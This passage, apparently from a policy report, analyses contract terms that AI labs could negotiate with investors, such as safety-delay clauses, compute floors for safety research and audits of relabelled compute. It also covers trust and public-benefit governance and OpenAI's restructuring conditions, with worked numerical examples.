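| Narrow field of use | Steering | Lower price | Weak: common, with unknown effects on research |
| Few, named and expiring options | Steering | Lower price, and a greater risk that the partner declines | Weak: mainly economic reasoning |
| Freedom to work with others | Steering | Lower price or tighter confidentiality | Weak: two histories of labs without it |
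| Limits on the partner's final say | Steering | Lower royalty or slower decisions | Weak: studies of contract design |
| Short, fixed publication delay | Pressure on basic research | Lower price, partly offset by cheaper recruitment | Weak: common, but protects only finished work |
| Unrestricted funds | Pressure on basic research | Less money for the partner's project | Moderate: good results in academic science, without a commercial partner |

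## What would protective terms look like in an AI lab's agreement, and would they hold?

An AI lab could ask an investor for four protections: a right to delay a release for safety reasons, a minimum share of computing power for safety and basic research, a rule that the partner's own products must pass the same safety review, and freedom to publish safety findings. The right to delay is the most likely to hold because the lab can invoke it alone. A computing minimum restricts the lab itself, and the investor may be happy for the lab to ignore it. No major AI lab appears to have published a contract with these terms, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on experience with drug contracts.

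### A safety delay that costs $5 billion

Suppose an investor must pay a lab $5 billion if the lab's revenue over the previous twelve months reaches $40 billion by 31 December. Existing models will bring in $37.5 billion. A new model, due on 1 October, should add $1 billion a month and take the total to $40.5 billion. In September the safety team finds that the new model sometimes helps users break into computer networks and asks for three months to fix the problem.

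The fix would cut the chance of a serious accident from 12% to 2%. An accident would cost the lab $30 billion, so the delay would save it an expected $3 billion. But the delay would also reduce its profit by $2 billion, because it must pay most of its computing bills whether or not the new model is on sale. On these figures alone, the lab would delay. The table adds the investor's payment under four versions of the contract.

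| Terms of the $5 billion payment | Lost profit | Loss on the payment | Total cost of delay | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due only if revenue reaches $40 billion by 31 December | $2 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion | Launch |
| Rises steadily from nothing at $35 billion of revenue to the full sum at $40 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Launch |
| Fixed date, but the money buys shares that another investor would take for $4.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Delay |
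| Deadline moves by the length of a safety delay | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion | Delay |

In the last row, the model goes on sale on 1 January, and revenue for the twelve months to 31 March reaches $40.5 billion. The lab gets its money three months late, which costs it about $100 million in interest at 8% a year. With the fixed deadline in the first row, the lab would delay only if the fix cut the risk of an accident by more than 23 percentage points, but with the extension, a cut of 7 points would be enough.

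An accident would also hurt people outside the lab. If their losses came to $70 billion, delaying the launch would be worth $10 billion to everyone combined. The $5 billion is a transfer between the investor and the lab, so it doesn't affect whether launching is a good idea, but under the fixed deadline it determines whether the lab launches.

Google receives shares for its conditional investment in Anthropic, so Anthropic's position is closer to the third row than the first. A weaker lab in a bad market might find no other buyer for its shares.

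### Drafting the right to delay

Investors have good reason to resist an extension, because if the model is late for ordinary engineering reasons, the lab can save $5 billion by calling it a safety delay. The contract would therefore need someone with no stake in the payment to confirm the safety problem in writing. It should also extend the deadline only by the actual delay, up to a limit of perhaps six months.

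Outside evaluators could confirm this. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They would see the test results that led to the delay, which an arbitrator hired months later might struggle to reconstruct.

Extending one deadline doesn't help with the lab's other bills. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and that those costs did not rise and fall with demand. It also reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. Three months of those payments would come to roughly $18 billion, more than three times the payment in the example. A lab would still earn money from its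 older models during a delay. However, a supplier that has already built the data centre would probably charge a lot for a right to suspend payments.

A lab with enough cash has less need of such a right. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the private share sale alongside it, which would more than cover that year's commitments. In the private sale, Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares, which counted towards money they had previously promised only if Anthropic met certain conditions. Anthropic now has that cash regardless of its release dates.

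### Meeting a 10% floor without doing more research

Suppose the contract requires the lab to devote 10% of its computing power to safety and basic research. The lab has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 40 of them for such research, so it is 60 short. It can make up the difference without reallocating any computing power by reclassifying 60 units of other work as safety or basic research.

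| Work | Units used, before and after the contract | Counted as research before | Counted as research after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety and basic research | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing the next chatbot for dangerous answers | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Training the chatbot to give answers people prefer | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Both kinds of product work can make a model safer, so the new labels aren't exactly false. The floor therefore needs a narrow definition, which could exclude any work the lab would have needed anyway to launch a planned product. The lab could agree to a separate minimum for product testing.

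An auditor could catch the relabelling by checking the job records, which list the programs that ran on the lab's chips and who requested them. If a "safety" training run produced the chatbot that went on sale, it was product work. The auditor could also compare the records with those from before the contract, and would find the same 35 units of testing under a new name.

The auditor would only need to check a sample of jobs. In the example, 60% of the claimed research is product work. If the auditor picks jobs at random, weighted by the computing power they used, checking five gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that is product work. If the lab had relabelled only 10%, the auditor would need to check 44. These figures assume that the auditor can recognize product work on sight, which is optimistic when one experiment serves both research and product development.

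Some of the records needed for a computing audit may soon exist. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and other worrying activity. Auditors could use the same logs, although Anthropic doesn't propose that.

The lab could also supply its oldest chips. If an old chip does a third as much work as a new one, 100 old chips do the work of about 33 new ones. Or it could postpone most of the research to the end of the contract, which OpenAI's vague promise of 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team arguably allowed. Measuring the computing work done each quarter would prevent both. Even then, the floor doesn't guarantee researchers, and a lab with too few of them could use up its quota on large, pointless experiments.

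An investor that receives a share of product revenue has more to lose from a floor than a cloud company that is paid for the chips either way.

### The partner's products and the lab's findings

After Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, a lab might want a term that bars the partner from releasing any product built on the lab's models until a joint review approves it. That promise is weak if the partner already has a copy of the model, since the product would be in use long before a court heard the case. The lab would be safer if it handed over each model only after the review and could withhold the next one if the partner skipped a step. The partner would reasonably ask for a time limit on reviews, because the two companies often sell to the same customers and the lab could otherwise use a review to delay a competing product.

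The lab could copy the short, fixed publication delay used in drug and university contracts. A safety finding may need the delay if it describes a way around a model's safeguards, and 90 days would give both companies time to repair them. The partner should not be able to remove a result merely because it makes the partner's product look unsafe, since customers most need those findings. The lab should also be free to tell a regulator at once.

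### What trusts, votes and corporate form can do

Anthropic's main protections lie outside its commercial contracts. Its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three through their special share. The trust could choose directors who would accept a loss to delay a dangerous model, or refuse to sign a contract that penalized delay.

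Those directors could not cancel a contract that Anthropic had already signed. The company would still owe its minimum cloud payments, and Google could still defer its funding after a missed revenue target. The trust also has no vote on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

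According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but they can't use their non-voting shares to replace directors who postpone a launch. Suppliers have contractual rights over some of Anthropic's financing, though Zinner notes this doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic). If a shareholder complained that a safety delay had lowered profits, the directors could point to this duty. The duty would not excuse the company from paying a supplier, and it does not require a delay, because the board could weigh the same interests and decide to launch. Under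 Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, but the members of the public it is supposed to benefit cannot.

### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

OpenAI accepted stricter duties when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, set conditions before agreeing not to object. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit's board.

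The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This duty to supply resources is the closest thing in OpenAI's public documents to a guaranteed minimum, but it sets no amount and reserves nothing for safety research.

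The memorandum doesn't mention commercial agreements with partners. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Signing a contract with a revenue deadline isn't on that list. A deal that amounted to selling a material part of the business would need the nonprofit's approval, but an ordinary revenue deadline would not. In the same month that OpenAI gained a committee that can stop a launch, it promised Microsoft another $250 billion of cloud spending, which it would still owe if the committee stopped one.

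If the committee halted a release, a partner that never signed the memorandum could presumably still claim whatever OpenAI owed it. The simplest remedy would be a clause in the commercial contract that automatically extends any deadline when the committee orders a halt. The order would also give the investor independent confirmation that the delay is real.

Critics disagree about how much the conditions are worth. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Weissman's objection is about whether the committee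 will ever use its powers, and no contract can guarantee that it will.

### Do published safety policies allow for a pause?

No major lab's published safety policy appears to say that its commercial contracts allow a pause. Anthropic came closest to promising to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in a February 2026 update, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant yet.

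Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. According to the current policy, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explanation concerns competitors and doesn't mention investors or contracts. The public goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are "not hard commitments".

The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic removed the commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is weak evidence of investor pressure, because a company that can raise so much is well placed to refuse unwelcome terms, and the competitive explanation would make sense even without new investors. The removal does show that a lab can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it starts to look like a burden. A contract that refers to the lab's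 safety policy should therefore specify the version in force at signing.

### Who would enforce the terms?

A lab has a strong financial reason to use a delay clause as a defence if an investor refuses to pay, and the dispute is about a date and a sum of money. A computing floor is less likely to be enforced, because only the investor can complain if the lab falls short, and the investor may prefer the extra product work. The contract could instead give the right to sue to the trust, the nonprofit or another body that wants the research done. That body would need the audit results and its own budget for lawyers.

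Outsiders would have trouble checking either term. Rijo explains that US securities rules let companies black out contract details that are not material and that they treat as confidential. That is how Anthropic could withhold Google's revenue targets. A delay clause contains no prices, so a lab could publish it without revealing much to competitors. Publishing a computing floor would reveal a little about the lab's budget, but an auditor could instead report only whether the lab had met it.

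Renegotiation is a more serious weakness. Suppose the lab has three months of cash left and the investor offers $2 billion now in exchange for dropping the delay clause. The lab will probably accept, just as biotechnology firms gave up important rights when money was scarce. The contract could guard against this by requiring the trust's consent to any change in the safety terms. The trust might still agree, since the lab could do no safety research if it went bankrupt, but it could demand something in return.

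OpenAI can't end its memorandum with California without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court will hear any dispute. The attorney general doesn't need OpenAI's money, so a funding crisis would affect only OpenAI's side of the agreement. A later attorney general might be more willing to relax the terms.

### The case against asking for these terms

Protective terms could leave the lab with less money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount its shares. Any discount evidently didn't stop the company from then holding the largest public offering on record. A smaller lab with less eager investors might lose more money through its protections.

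The loss of funding would have to be very large before a floor reduced the total amount of safety and basic research. In the example, the lab devotes 4% of its computing power to this research without a floor and 10% with one. If the lab really complied, its funding could fall by 60% before this research fell below its old level. However, a lab with 40% of its former budget might no longer have advanced models to study, so the research could lose much of its value well before that point.

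Competition is a stronger objection to the floor than to the delay clause. An unused delay clause barely affects the lab, whereas the floor would take 60 of its 1,000 units away from products every day. A rival without a floor could use that 6% to build a better chatbot and win customers. If the most careful labs accept such terms and then fall behind, less careful labs will build more of the most capable systems.

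A lab already committed to safety might also need no contract. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gives no figure. A contractual floor would set a number that somebody could check, and it would still apply under a less committed chief executive.

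A law that applied to every lab would remove the competitive disadvantage, and Amodei now argues for legislation that includes limits on the pace of development. Without such a law, a contract could make the floor conditional, for instance 10% while named rivals accept a similar minimum and 5% otherwise. Some commitments in Anthropic's safety policy already apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are doing the same, but it would have little basis for that confidence while their contracts remain secret.
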